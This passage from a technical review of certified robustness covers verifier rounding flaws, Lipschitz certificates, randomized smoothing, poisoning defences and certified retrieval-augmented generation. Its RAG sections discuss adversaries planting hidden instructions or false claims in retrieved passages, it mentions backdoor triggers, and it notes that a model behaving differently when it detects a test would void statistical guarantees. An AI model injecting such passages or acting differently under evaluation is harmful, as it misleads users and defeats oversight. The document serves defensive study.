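Rounding also makes the order of a calculation matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the first addition rounds away the 1. Subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same network can produce different results on different machines.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, attacked verifiers by building networks that detect the precision or order of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A verifier that analyses the network in exact arithmetic, or runs it under conditions that differ from deployment, covers only the harmless behaviour. None of the verifiers they tested bounded what these networks did once deployed. They also proved that the deployed network can differ from the exact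 one by any amount, so a fixed safety factor won't help.

Murray's allowance for rounding holds for any order of addition, so it deals with this problem for the simple networks the method covers. Szász and colleagues suggest another approach, fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit.

### Constants that somebody estimated

The certifiers above are designed to calculate an upper limit on the constant, but for large networks researchers have often estimated the constant from samples. An early example was the CLEVER score, which Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018. It measures how steeply the margin changes at random points near an input, uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope, and divides the margin by that slope.

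Ian Goodfellow objected in the same year that the score can greatly overstate robustness when a network's gradients are hidden. If the margin changes in sudden steps, as it does in a network with thermometer encoding, nearly every sampled slope is zero and the network looks perfectly stable. Weng and colleagues responded by replacing the steps with smooth approximations, much as Athalye and colleagues did in their attacks. That made the score more useful, but it is still an estimate and doesn't guarantee robustness.

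*Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an incorrect constant can get through a check. It describes a program that checks whether a robot can safely carry out a planned sequence of movements. The program uses a simulator, a few observations of the real robot, and a Lipschitz constant that somebody must declare, which limits how much the simulator's error can change from one situation to another. It then calculates a tube that should contain every possible path, and issues a certificate if the tube avoids all obstacles.

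Before doing this, the program checks the declared constant against the observations and stops if the simulator's error differs between any two of them by more than the constant and the measurement noise allow. But suppose the observations are at positions 0 and 1, where the error is zero, and the error rises to 3 halfway between them. Any declared constant, even zero, would pass the check, although the true constant is at least 6.

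Huang and colleagues deliberately declared a constant that was too small. The constant they measured over the tested region was 31.71 times larger, but the declared one passed the check because it was consistent with the observations. The resulting tube was too narrow, and the program certified a plan that took the simulated robot into an obstacle. When they halved the declared constant, the check caught the mistake in only 9 of 140 conditions.

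Observations can disprove a declared constant but never confirm it. A safety factor like the 2.5 that Scrivens applied to estimated constants would have been far too small here. Huang and colleagues recommend deriving the constant from the robot's physics, using known limits on quantities such as its mass, or from a separately certified model.

### When the certificate is true but the answer is wrong

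In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) studied small networks that read electrical signals from the brain and work out which of four movements a person is imagining. Under attack, one network's average accuracy fell from 59.4% to 33.7%, while guessing would give 25%. The certificate nevertheless remained valid for all nine people in the study.

A certificate can remain valid when the system fails because it only limits how far the network's output can move, to at most L × ε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the size of the corruption. If L is a true upper limit on the network's sensitivity, this bound holds for every network, robust or not. For example, if L is 1,000 and ε is 0.25, the bound allows the output to move by up to 250, while a movement of 3 could be enough to change the answer.

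The usual certificate compares output movement with the margin. Bindra also calculated this certificate, and it certified none of the answers at any corruption size above zero, so it would not have given users false assurance. The study is therefore good evidence against treating a limit on output movement as a safety certificate, but not against certificates based on the margin. Bindra also describes the gap as independent of network type because two older methods lost similar amounts of accuracy, but those methods had no certificates.

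Certificates based on the margin show only that an answer is stable, so the answer can still be wrong. According to Brau and colleagues, a model that is confidently wrong will stay confidently wrong throughout the certified region.

In some of the networks that Murray tested, certificates for wrong answers are common. With exact arithmetic, 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 images have a certificate, but only 35.95% have both a certificate and the correct answer, so about 22% of the certificates are for wrong answers. For a network that distinguishes two kinds of particle collision, the figures are 82.88% and 62.69%, so the share is about 24%. Certified accuracy excludes these cases, but calculating it requires the correct answers, which users of a deployed system don't have.

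### Does certified robustness imply security?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate does not yet show that a system is safe. They point out that a certificate is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer, though researchers often describe it as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest harmful input. If an adversary has already altered an image so that the network misreads it, the altered image can have its own certificate, and the nearest different answer may be the correct one. A network that gives the same answer to everything has a certificate for every input, including those it gets wrong.

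Cullen and colleagues conclude that a user can't tell from a certificate whether somebody has tampered with an input. That is true, but a certificate can still show that any tampering didn't change the network's answer. Suppose the adversary can change an image by at most 0.1, and the image that arrives has a certified distance of 0.2. The original image lies within 0.1 of it, inside the certified region, so the network would have given the original the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee works against an adversary with a known limit. Their argument is strongest when nobody knows the limit or when the adversary makes a kind of change the certificate doesn't cover.

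Even a barely visible change to a picture can fall outside the CIFAR-10 network's certificates, which cover changes with an overall length of up to 0.141. Moving all 3,072 colour values in a picture by one step on the usual 256-level scale gives a length of 0.217. Rotating or shifting the picture slightly can produce a much greater length.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an adversary by showing where not to search, so they recommend withholding them from untrusted users. They answer the objection that partial protection is better than none by saying that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other precautions. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence about how users respond and call for research on it.

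### When the proof covers only a model of the world

A proof about a robot in a simulator may also fail for the real robot, because the two may move differently. Huang and colleagues prove that observations alone can't guarantee that the proof carries over. Two robots can behave identically in every observed situation but differently in one that the plan passes through. A program given only the observations can't tell them apart, so a safe tube must contain both paths. Without some limit on how much the robots can differ, no finite tube is wide enough.

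Huang and colleagues compared their program with a simpler method, which takes one limit on the simulator's error from the observations and applies it everywhere. In a simulation of a moving point, the simpler method certified every plan that left the observed region. Its tubes contained none of the true paths, and half of the certified plans hit an obstacle. With a correct constant, their program certified none of the plans that left the region and 99.8% of the safe plans that stayed within it.

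In a vehicle simulation, more data made the simpler method worse outside the observed region. Its tubes contained 42.2% of the true paths there with 25 observations, but only 4.5% with 400. The extra observations all came from inside the observed region, where the simulator's error was easy to predict, so the method's uncertainty estimates shrank even where it had no data.

### How much certified accuracy depends on chance

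Even correct certificates can give a misleading picture of a training method. A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training data. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks on handwritten digits, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracy was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. For each network, a verifier tried to prove that changes of up to 0.007 per pixel would not alter the network's answers on 100 test images. It succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points across networks.

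The spread is partly due to the proofs starting to fail at 0.007. The average share drops from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001, so the observed spread could arise if the seeds shifted the point of failure by only about 0.001. Some of the spread may also come from the verifier, which had five minutes per image and may have been less effective on some networks than on others.

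For networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the corruption limit. Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers on certified robustness, whose largest reported improvements ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a reason to be cautious about those improvements, but Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, and networks trained for certification may vary less.

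A developer could train many networks and keep the one with the most certificates. To see whether such an advantage holds on other images, Le and Cao split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' results on each. For digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.966, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars pictures, it was as low as 0.311. Chance could explain much of this low correlation because each half had only 50 images, but a developer who picks the best of ten networks should still test that network on new images before reporting the result.

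### Which of these failures have been repaired?

Defenders of certification can reply that most of these failures come from bad programs or careless claims, both of which researchers can fix. This is largely true of the programs. Tobler and colleagues reported the bugs to the developers, and their own certifier comes with a machine-checked proof. Gram iteration avoids underestimating a layer's constant. The exact version took tens of hours for one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, but Murray's 64-bit version accounts for its own rounding and takes under 20 seconds for the whole network.

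The fix for rounding errors is less complete. Murray checked the mathematics with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python code. The program handles only simple networks without attention and needs more than 16 bits of precision. Other verifiers still give wrong verdicts. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed around rounding errors on which 3% of the verdicts were wrong.

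Checking the margin instead of the output's movement solves the problem in Bindra's study, and most work on certified classifiers already does this. Reporting results for several seeds would be just as simple, though slow when every proof takes minutes. But no improvement to a certifier can show that a declared constant holds where nobody has checked it, or that a stable answer is correct. Showing either requires information from outside the network and its test data.

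## How can behaviour under corruption be certified usefully?

A useful certificate gives a limit U that is sound for the system in use, covers the corruption that could occur there, and is no higher than a threshold t fixed beforehand. A user with such a limit doesn't need to know how far below it the measured error lies. No method provides this for every system, but several provide it for one kind of corruption, and the simplest only requires counting votes.

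### An exact certificate from a vote

Suppose a system reads ten documents separately, lets each one vote for an answer, and returns the answer with the most votes. Eight documents vote for A and two for B. A corrupted document can change only its own vote, so each corruption reduces A's lead by at most two:

| Corrupted documents | Worst result for A | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 to 2 | A |
| 2 | 6 to 4 | A |
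| 3 | 5 to 5 | tie |
| 4 | 4 to 6 | B |

The answer is safe as long as the lead is more than twice the number of corrupted documents. Two corruptions cannot change the answer, but an adversary who turns three of A's documents into votes for B forces a tie, so nobody could prove a higher limit without relying on a tie-breaking rule. The certificate is therefore exact, and U equals w.

The calculation adds up the influence of every altered item, which the √K bound for Latent Posterior Factors does not do. It works because each document has at most one vote. The drawback is that voting does not weight documents by confidence.

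Here too, a certified answer can be wrong. If eight documents copy the same false claim from one website, the false answer wins 8 to 2 and gets the same certificate.

### Language models that answer from retrieved documents

Many language-model products search for relevant passages and put them in the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An adversary who gets a page into the search results can write false claims or hidden instructions into it. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) defend against this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* with RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers.

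For multiple-choice questions, the second step is a majority vote. Free-text answers are harder to combine, because a simple vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore counts keywords, keeps those that occur in enough of the answers, and asks the model to answer again using only these keywords.

To certify the result against one malicious passage among ten, the researchers work from the nine genuine passages that would remain:

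1. Have the model answer from each genuine passage separately. It may reply "I don't know".
2. Count how many of the answers contain each keyword.
3. Calculate the threshold for keeping a keyword. For short answers it is 3, or a fifth of the number of answers other than "I don't know" if that is lower.
4. Sort the keywords. Those that reach the threshold will stay whatever the attacker does, and those that would miss it even with one more vote can never stay. The attacker decides about the rest.
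5. Run the model on every set of keywords the attacker could produce, and record the worst answer.

Suppose all nine genuine passages produce an answer. With the malicious one there are ten, so the threshold is 2. "Everest" has seven votes, "Nepal" two, and "Himalaya" and "Tibet" one each. "Everest" and "Nepal" stay, and the attacker can add "Himalaya", "Tibet", both or neither. A word that no genuine answer contains, such as "Fuji", gets only the attacker's vote and drops out. That leaves four possible sets of keywords, and if the model answers correctly from all four, no malicious passage can make it answer wrongly.

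The printed algorithm misses one case, however, because it considers only words from genuine answers. If only four genuine passages produce an answer, the threshold is a fifth of the five answers, or 1, and the attacker's vote alone is enough to keep "Fuji". Refusing a certificate whenever the threshold is no higher than the number of malicious passages would fix this. Unless the program already does this, some of the reported certificates may be unsound.

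Xiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 short-answer questions about recent news, using Mistral-7B and one malicious passage out of ten. They also tried a version that adds up the next-token probabilities the model computes from each passage, so a malicious passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

| System | Accuracy without attack | Under hidden instructions | Under false claims | Certified accuracy |
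|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 69% | 5% | 16% | none |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 72% | 72% | 38% |
| RobustRAG, token probabilities | 62% | 57% | 56% | 37% |

With keywords, the measured error is 28% and the bound is 62%. Both attacks were originally aimed at ordinary RAG, so an attack designed for RobustRAG might do more damage. With only 100 questions, the certified accuracy could differ by about ten percentage points on a larger set. The plain vote does much better on multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy is 81% and its certified accuracy is 71%. A user who can accept 30% errors therefore has a proof that the error stays within that limit on these multiple-choice questions, but not on the short-answer ones.

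RobustRAG takes between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG to answer a question. Certification can take much longer, since 15 undecided keywords produce 32,768 possible keyword sets, and the procedure stops if there are more than 15. Certification also requires the correct answer, so developers can use it to evaluate a system but not to label each answer the system gives in use. Certified accuracy falls to zero when five of the ten passages are malicious, and the method does not yet handle questions that require facts from several passages.

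For longer texts, some of the "certifiable" scores come from the worst of 100 responses sampled from a much larger set. These scores, which Xiang and colleagues mark as approximations, are not guarantees, because a response outside the sample could be worse.

### A faster successor with a weaker guarantee

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) saves time by combining the passages before the model answers. It retrieves eight passages, forms all 56 possible sets of three, and turns each set into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its content. It selects the set whose embedding has more than half of the others within the smallest distance. The model then receives a weighted average of the embeddings of the three passages in that set.

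In the reported tests, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. With Mistral-7B on one collection of questions, PRA-RAG answered 62% correctly under attack and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. RobustRAG answered 66% correctly and gave the attacker's answer 9% of the time.

Unlike those measurements, the guarantee concerns the angle by which poisoned passages can turn the embedding of the selected set. The average certified limits under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or 48 to 134 degrees, where the maximum possible is 180. The proof doesn't connect this angle to the answers, so a user who wants at most 30% wrong answers can't tell from the limit whether the system meets that threshold. The theorem also applies to the selected set's embedding, not to the weighted average that the model receives.

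The guarantee requires that more than half of the sets contain no poisoned passage. With one poisoned passage out of eight, 35 of the 56 sets are clean. With two, only 20 are, and the guarantee no longer applies. A vote among eight passages that all agree would withstand three poisoned passages. One of Tan and colleagues' tests used sets of five, with four of 20 passages poisoned. Only 28% of those sets are clean, but the results still include a certified limit.

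Even when most sets are clean, the method is proven to select a clean one only if sets with a poisoned passage lie clearly apart from the others. An adversary who knows how the embeddings work could try to write passages that violate this condition.

### Randomized smoothing

Voting can also protect a single input, such as a photograph, if the votes come from many noisy copies of it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier into a smoothed one that returns the most common answer when random noise is added to the input. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ for every colour value. To certify an answer, their program does the following:

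1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that class.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit p on the true share of votes for the class, with a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and a certified radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A normal variable has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Suppose σ is 0.5, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and 90,300 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat". The lower limit p is then about 0.900, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, and the radius is 0.64. No change with an overall length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. On a CIFAR-10 image, such a change could move every colour value by almost three of the 256 levels.

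The formula follows from the worst case. When an adversary moves the image by some distance, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by the same distance. "Cat" loses its majority soonest if the boundary of the "cat" region is flat and at right angles to this movement, with a share p of the cloud on the "cat" side. That boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. When the image reaches it, half of the cloud is on each side, so "cat" no longer has a majority.

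If p is the only thing known about the classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius. A real network's boundaries are not flat, so its true safe distance may be greater. The certificate applies only to the vote, and tiny, deliberately chosen changes may still fool the original network. Because the guarantee is about the vote, random noise can support a worst-case claim here, although it was a poor substitute for an attack in Sutton and colleagues' experiments.

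The method requires no knowledge of the network's structure, so it worked for ImageNet when other certificates did not:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without corruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii require more noise, which makes the images harder to recognize. Using more copies increases the radius very little. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius is about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise it to about 4.35σ.

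Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies of the picture, but the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An adversary can cause abstentions by moving a picture almost to the edge of its certified region, where the vote is so close that the classifier often abstains.

### Rotations, blur and changes of brightness

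A slight rotation changes many pixels at once, so it usually falls far outside a certified radius. Brightness changes also change many pixels at once, and *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random ones of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

These changes are large when measured in pixels, but a few numbers can describe them, such as an angle or a brightness level, so TSS adds the noise to those numbers. To certify an answer against brightness changes, it classifies many copies of the picture with randomly changed brightness and takes a vote. Making a picture brighter by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as making it brighter by 0.3, so an adversary's change only shifts the random changes by a fixed amount, as in ordinary smoothing. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and p is 0.9, the answer is safe for brightness changes of up to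 0.26. The same approach works for blur, though exponential noise gives better results there.

Rotation is harder because a rotated picture has to be fitted back onto a grid of pixels, so rotating by 10 degrees twice does not give quite the same picture as rotating by 20 degrees once. TSS checks many closely spaced angles and calculates how much the picture at any angle in between can differ from the nearest one checked. It certifies the whole range if ordinary smoothing covers that difference at every angle checked.

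On ImageNet, TSS certified 30.4% of pictures as correctly classified under every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. A certificate covers only the transformations it was computed for, so a rotation certificate does not cover a photograph taken from a different position.

### Corrupted training data

An adversary may also corrupt a system's training data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) considers an adversary who can insert or remove a limited number of training examples to change the system's answers to chosen inputs. A certificate for one input gives the number of insertions or removals that its answer can withstand.

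In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) again use a vote. They divide the training examples into many groups, train a separate model on each group, and return the answer that most models give. They assign each example to a group by applying a formula to its content alone, so adding an example doesn't move any of the others. Inserting or removing an example can therefore affect only one model and change only one vote.

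For handwritten digits, at least half of the test images have been certified against more than 500 insertions or removals of training images. This requires the winning label to lead by more than 1,000 votes, so there must be more than 1,000 models, each trained on fewer than 60 of the 60,000 training images on average. That many images is enough to learn digits but not most other tasks.

A voting method that withstands changes equal to 1% of the training set needs a number of models greater than 2% of the number of examples. This leaves fewer than 50 examples per model on average, however large the training set is. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that voting methods assume the poisoned examples are a small fraction of the dataset.

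In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) have the same models vote in a second round between the two leading classes, so models that first voted for a losing class still affect the result. This raised certified accuracy by up to 3 or 4 percentage points over the standard methods, and by about 12 to 27 points when they applied it to an improved version of the partition method.

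In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) follow one training run instead of training many models. At every step, they calculate a range for each weight that contains its value under any allowed change to the data. After training, they check whether an answer stays the same for every set of weights within these ranges.

Suppose each training step uses 100 examples, limits each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, and moves a weight by 0.1 times the average gradient. An adversary who controls one of the 100 examples can shift the weight by at most 0.002 in the first step. At the next step, the honest examples' gradients are uncertain too, because they depend on the weights. After 1,000 steps, the direct effect of the corrupted example alone could add up to 2, which may be larger than the weight. The method is sound, but its ranges can become too wide to certify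 anything, for much the same reasons that interval bounds on deep networks do.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used such ranges for their hate-speech classifier, but the proofs cover only the training of that small classifier and take the language model it is built on as given.

Some poisoning attacks plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the trained model misbehave whenever it appears in an input. *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) extends smoothing to this case by adding noise to the training data as well as the test input. This gives a probabilistic certificate that a backdoor of limited size has failed.

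### Statistical limits for systems too large to verify

If no proof is feasible, testers can still limit how often a system fails under conditions they can sample. Suppose it passes n independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.99%. A system that failed in 1% of cases would have about a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million.

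The limit doesn't depend on the system's size or design, but it holds only for the distribution from which the testers drew the trials. If one request in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the system fail, 300 ordinary requests will probably all succeed, but an adversary who knows the phrase can cause a failure every time. The limit also assumes independent trials, and 300 rewordings of the same request are not independent. If a developer tests 20 versions that each fail in 1% of cases, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes all 300 trials.

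Weber relaxes the dependence on one distribution by bounding the average loss for every distribution within a given distance of the original. In the simplest case, if the probability of any event differs by at most two percentage points between testing and use, a failure rate of at most 1% in testing means at most 3% in use. But the two-point limit needs a justification that observations from testing alone can't provide.

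In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues accept that a statistical guarantee is weaker than a deterministic one, but they consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible in practice because the environment is too uncertain. They propose running a monitor beside the network that accepts decisions resembling past correct ones and rejects those resembling past mistakes. Statistical bounds would then apply to the accepted decisions. The share of inputs the monitor accepts also matters, because a monitor that rejected everything would be safe but useless. They leave deriving a combined guarantee to future work.

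### Letting an authority set the threshold

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a way to use statistical limits in regulation. In the first stage, a public authority, rather than the developer, fixes the acceptable failure probability t and the range of conditions in which the system must work. In the second, a tool calculates an upper limit U on the failure rate, and the system passes only if U ≤ t. Levy and Perl argue that current regulation, including the EU's AI Act, specifies neither an acceptable failure probability nor a method for checking that a system meets it.

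RoMA, a proposed tool, applies random changes to an input and records, for each changed version, the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, sometimes after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to estimate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen level. An extended version averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

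On small networks that advise aircraft, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, while exact counting took hours. An error of 1% is small enough for a threshold of 5%, but far too large for the example Levy and Perl use to illustrate the proposal, an emergency braking system with a threshold of one failure in a billion operating hours.

The allowance for chance is also too large. At 99% confidence, the inequality they use requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to bring the allowance below one in a billion, even if the tool finds no failures. The threshold is per hour, but the tool estimates failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so the limit per image would have to be far lower still if one misread image counted as a failure. The braking example includes no measured failure rate.

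Levy and Perl state that the tool covers random changes, not attacks, and that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. They also report that the values are often not normally distributed when the tool adds random typing errors to a language model's input text. The formal guarantee then no longer applies, although the estimate was still accurate in one comparison, at 94.44% against a true 94.61%.

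One proposed remedy is to narrow the conditions until the values are normally distributed, and to mark the rest as uncertified. This weakens the best feature of the proposal. If the authority has decided that the system must cope with typing errors, a certificate for replacing words with similar ones does not show that it can. Counting failures in independent trials would avoid the assumption of normality, but would require many more trials for very low thresholds.

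### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in what somebody has to know about the corruption:

| Method | Assumption | Main cost | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over separate documents | At most a stated number are corrupted | One model run per document | Answers that combine documents, errors that documents share |
| Randomized smoothing | The change has a limited overall length | About 100,000 runs per certificate, lower accuracy | Larger changes |
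| TSS | The change is of a named type and range | Many runs, extra calculation for rotations | Every other type of change |
| Partitioned training data | A limited number of examples change | Many models, each with little data | Corruption of more than a tiny share |
| Bounds on the training run | Limited changes, known training procedure | Extra calculation at every step | Long training runs of large models |
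| Statistical limit | Independent trials that resemble use | About 3 trials divided by the limit sought | Adversaries, changed conditions |

Exact verification and networks with a small Lipschitz constant give stronger guarantees for small changes to an input, but neither yet works for a frontier language model. Splitting such a model's training data among separate models would leave each with far too little text to learn from. Smoothing needs a fixed list of possible answers and an input that stays usable when noise is added, so it suits images better than instructions or computer code.

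Voting over documents is more practical because it needs no access to the model's weights. Developers can use it with any model that gives the same output for the same input. It protects against a few bad sources but not against a malicious user, and an adversary who controls half of the search results can defeat it.

Statistical limits on the failure rate apply to a model of any size, but they depend on reviewers recognizing failures. If reviewers notice only half of them, 300 trials without a recorded failure support a limit of about 2% instead of 1%. Even 300 trials may be expensive for an AI agent that works for hours on each task, and developers have to repeat them after every update. The trials also have to be hard for the model to distinguish from real use, because the limit wouldn't carry over to real use if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

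Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the scale of use. A service that handles a million requests a day could stay within that limit and still fail 10,000 times a day.

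## What should be reported in place of the ratio?

Few research teams can certify a system against every kind of corruption it might face. But any team with a bound and a test can report them in a way that lets readers reach a verdict. A table with one row for each corruption level would do this, and each column would prevent a particular mistake:

| Column | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Items actually altered | Counting a test without any corruption as a pass |
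| Ceiling (M) | Relying on a bound that no system could exceed |
| Threshold (t), fixed beforehand | Choosing the standard after seeing the result |
| Bound (U) | Treating a failed attack as a guarantee |
| Largest error found by the strongest attack (e) | Hiding a few disasters in an average |
| Number of trials | Reading "no failures in ten trials" as "no failures" |
| Verdict | Calling a system "verified" because e is below U |

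The number of trials matters because ten independent trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%. The verdict is "proved" if U ≤ t, "refuted" if e > t and "undecided" otherwise. A note under the table should give the attack's name, how long it ran and whether its designers knew how the system works. The competition result for the CIFAR-10 network would fill every column except the threshold.

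### The table for Latent Posterior Factors

Agboola provides about half of this information for the experiment that altered evidence about 100 synthetic companies. The preprint gives no threshold, so the L1 change of 0.5 used below is only illustrative. An L1 change can reduce the top class's lead over any other class by at most the same amount, so a change of 0.5 would not alter the top class for a company where that class leads by more than 0.5.

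| Fraction altered | Items altered | Ceiling | Threshold (illustrative) | Bound as printed | Largest change found | Trials | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | not given (0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.316 | not given (mean 0.000) | 10 | nothing to test |
| 0.1 | not given (0 or 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.632 | not given (mean 0.000) | 10 | undecided |
| 0.2 | not given (1 or 2) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.265 | not given (mean 0.115) | 10 | undecided |
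| 0.3 | not given (1 or 3) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.897 | not given (mean 0.115) | 10 | undecided |
| 0.5 | not given (2 or 5) | 2 | 0.5 | 3.162 (above ceiling) | not given (mean 0.122) | 10 | undecided |

The bracketed item counts come from applying the theorem's rounding rule to sets of five and ten, the two sizes the preprint mentions. Agboola does not describe a search for the most harmful replacements, so even the largest measured change might be far below the worst case.

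The four "undecided" verdicts do not depend on the faults in the theorem, because the printed bounds are above the threshold. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, the last three rows would change to "refuted", since the largest change cannot be smaller than the mean. Printing the largest change and the number of altered items would probably have taken a few more lines of code.

### Four checks on the numbers

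Testers can check whether a test can fail by running it on a deliberately broken system. Suppose they make the program completely reverse its prediction for 60 of the 100 companies whenever any evidence changes. The mean L1 change is then 1.2, which is below the printed bound of 1.265 for f = 0.2, so the broken system passes. Comparing the largest change, which is 2, with a threshold of 0.5 would reveal the fault.

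Certificates need the same kind of control. Cullen and colleagues' classifier, which gives every input the same class, can serve as one. If that class always gets 75% of the vote, randomized smoothing with a noise level of 0.5 gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34. A developer who counts certificates would report that 100% of the pictures are certified, but with ten equally common classes the certified accuracy is only 10%.

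A second check is to construct a case that comes close to the bound. Suppose ten items all give class A a probability of 1, and a system averages them. Replacing one with an item that gives class B a probability of 1 changes the average from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), an L1 change of 0.2. The general limit for averaging, f × δ, is also 0.2 here, because f is 0.1 and δ is 2. This shows that nobody can lower the limit without further assumptions. A particular deployed system may still be less fragile, since its evidence may never look like this. If a constructed case exceeds the bound, the theorem is false, as happened with the √K bound.

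A program can often solve small cases exactly. If each company has five items, two of them are altered and there are 20 possible replacements for each, there are 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 possible corruptions per company. Trying all 400,000 for the 100 companies gives the true worst case for that list of replacements, which can then be compared with what the attack found. If the true worst case is 1.2 and the attack found 0.9, the attack missed a quarter of the damage.

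Success on small cases may not carry over to larger ones. Levy and Perl checked their statistical tool against an exact method on aircraft networks. On slightly larger networks, the exact method ran out of time after 24 hours, so there was nothing to compare the tool's results with.

The last check is whether the deployed system meets the theorem's premises. If Agboola had let a program compare 0.01 with 1/6, it would have reported a failure. Another premise in the preprint is that the items are independent given the true class. Agboola reports an average correlation of 0.12, attributes it to causes such as several articles citing the same source, and considers it within tolerance. But the theorem contains no tolerance, and the effect can be large. If the errors of K items have this correlation, averaging them reduces the noise only as much as this number of independent items would:

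K / (1 + 0.12 × (K − 1))

The result is about 5 for 10 items and about 8 for 100, so a correlation that looks weak can remove most of the benefit of extra evidence.

Researchers can sometimes design an experiment to satisfy a premise. Catak's bound for quantum classifiers requires that the error be estimated from runs not used in training, so the experiments used fresh runs for the estimate. Premises about rare events are harder to check. Levy and Perl's tool tests whether its measurements follow a normal curve before relying on one. But a limit of one in a billion depends on the shape of the curve six standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 1,000 rarely includes values more than about three above.

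### An interval instead of a ratio

The measured error and the bound are the lower and upper ends of an interval that contains w. Dividing one by the other discards the scale. For example, the intervals from 0.01 to 0.05 and from 0.2 to 1 both give a ratio of 20%, but if the largest acceptable error is 0.1, the first system is proved acceptable and the second has already failed.

Intervals from different studies can also be combined. If one team shows that w lies between 0.1 and 0.6, and another shows that it lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for the same system, corruption and error measure, then w lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The two ratios, 17% and 25%, can't be combined in any useful way.

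The ratio is still worth reporting next to the two numbers when it is close to 1, because that means neither the attack nor the proof can improve much. It also helps researchers study a proof method across many systems whose errors differ in scale, as in the 525 simulated set-ups of the work on training in imagination.

### A fixed limit in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long compared a conservative calculation with a limit that somebody else set. The fuel in most power reactors sits inside thin metal tubes called cladding. If a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to keep the tubes from overheating. The US regulation, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and also limits oxidation and hydrogen production.

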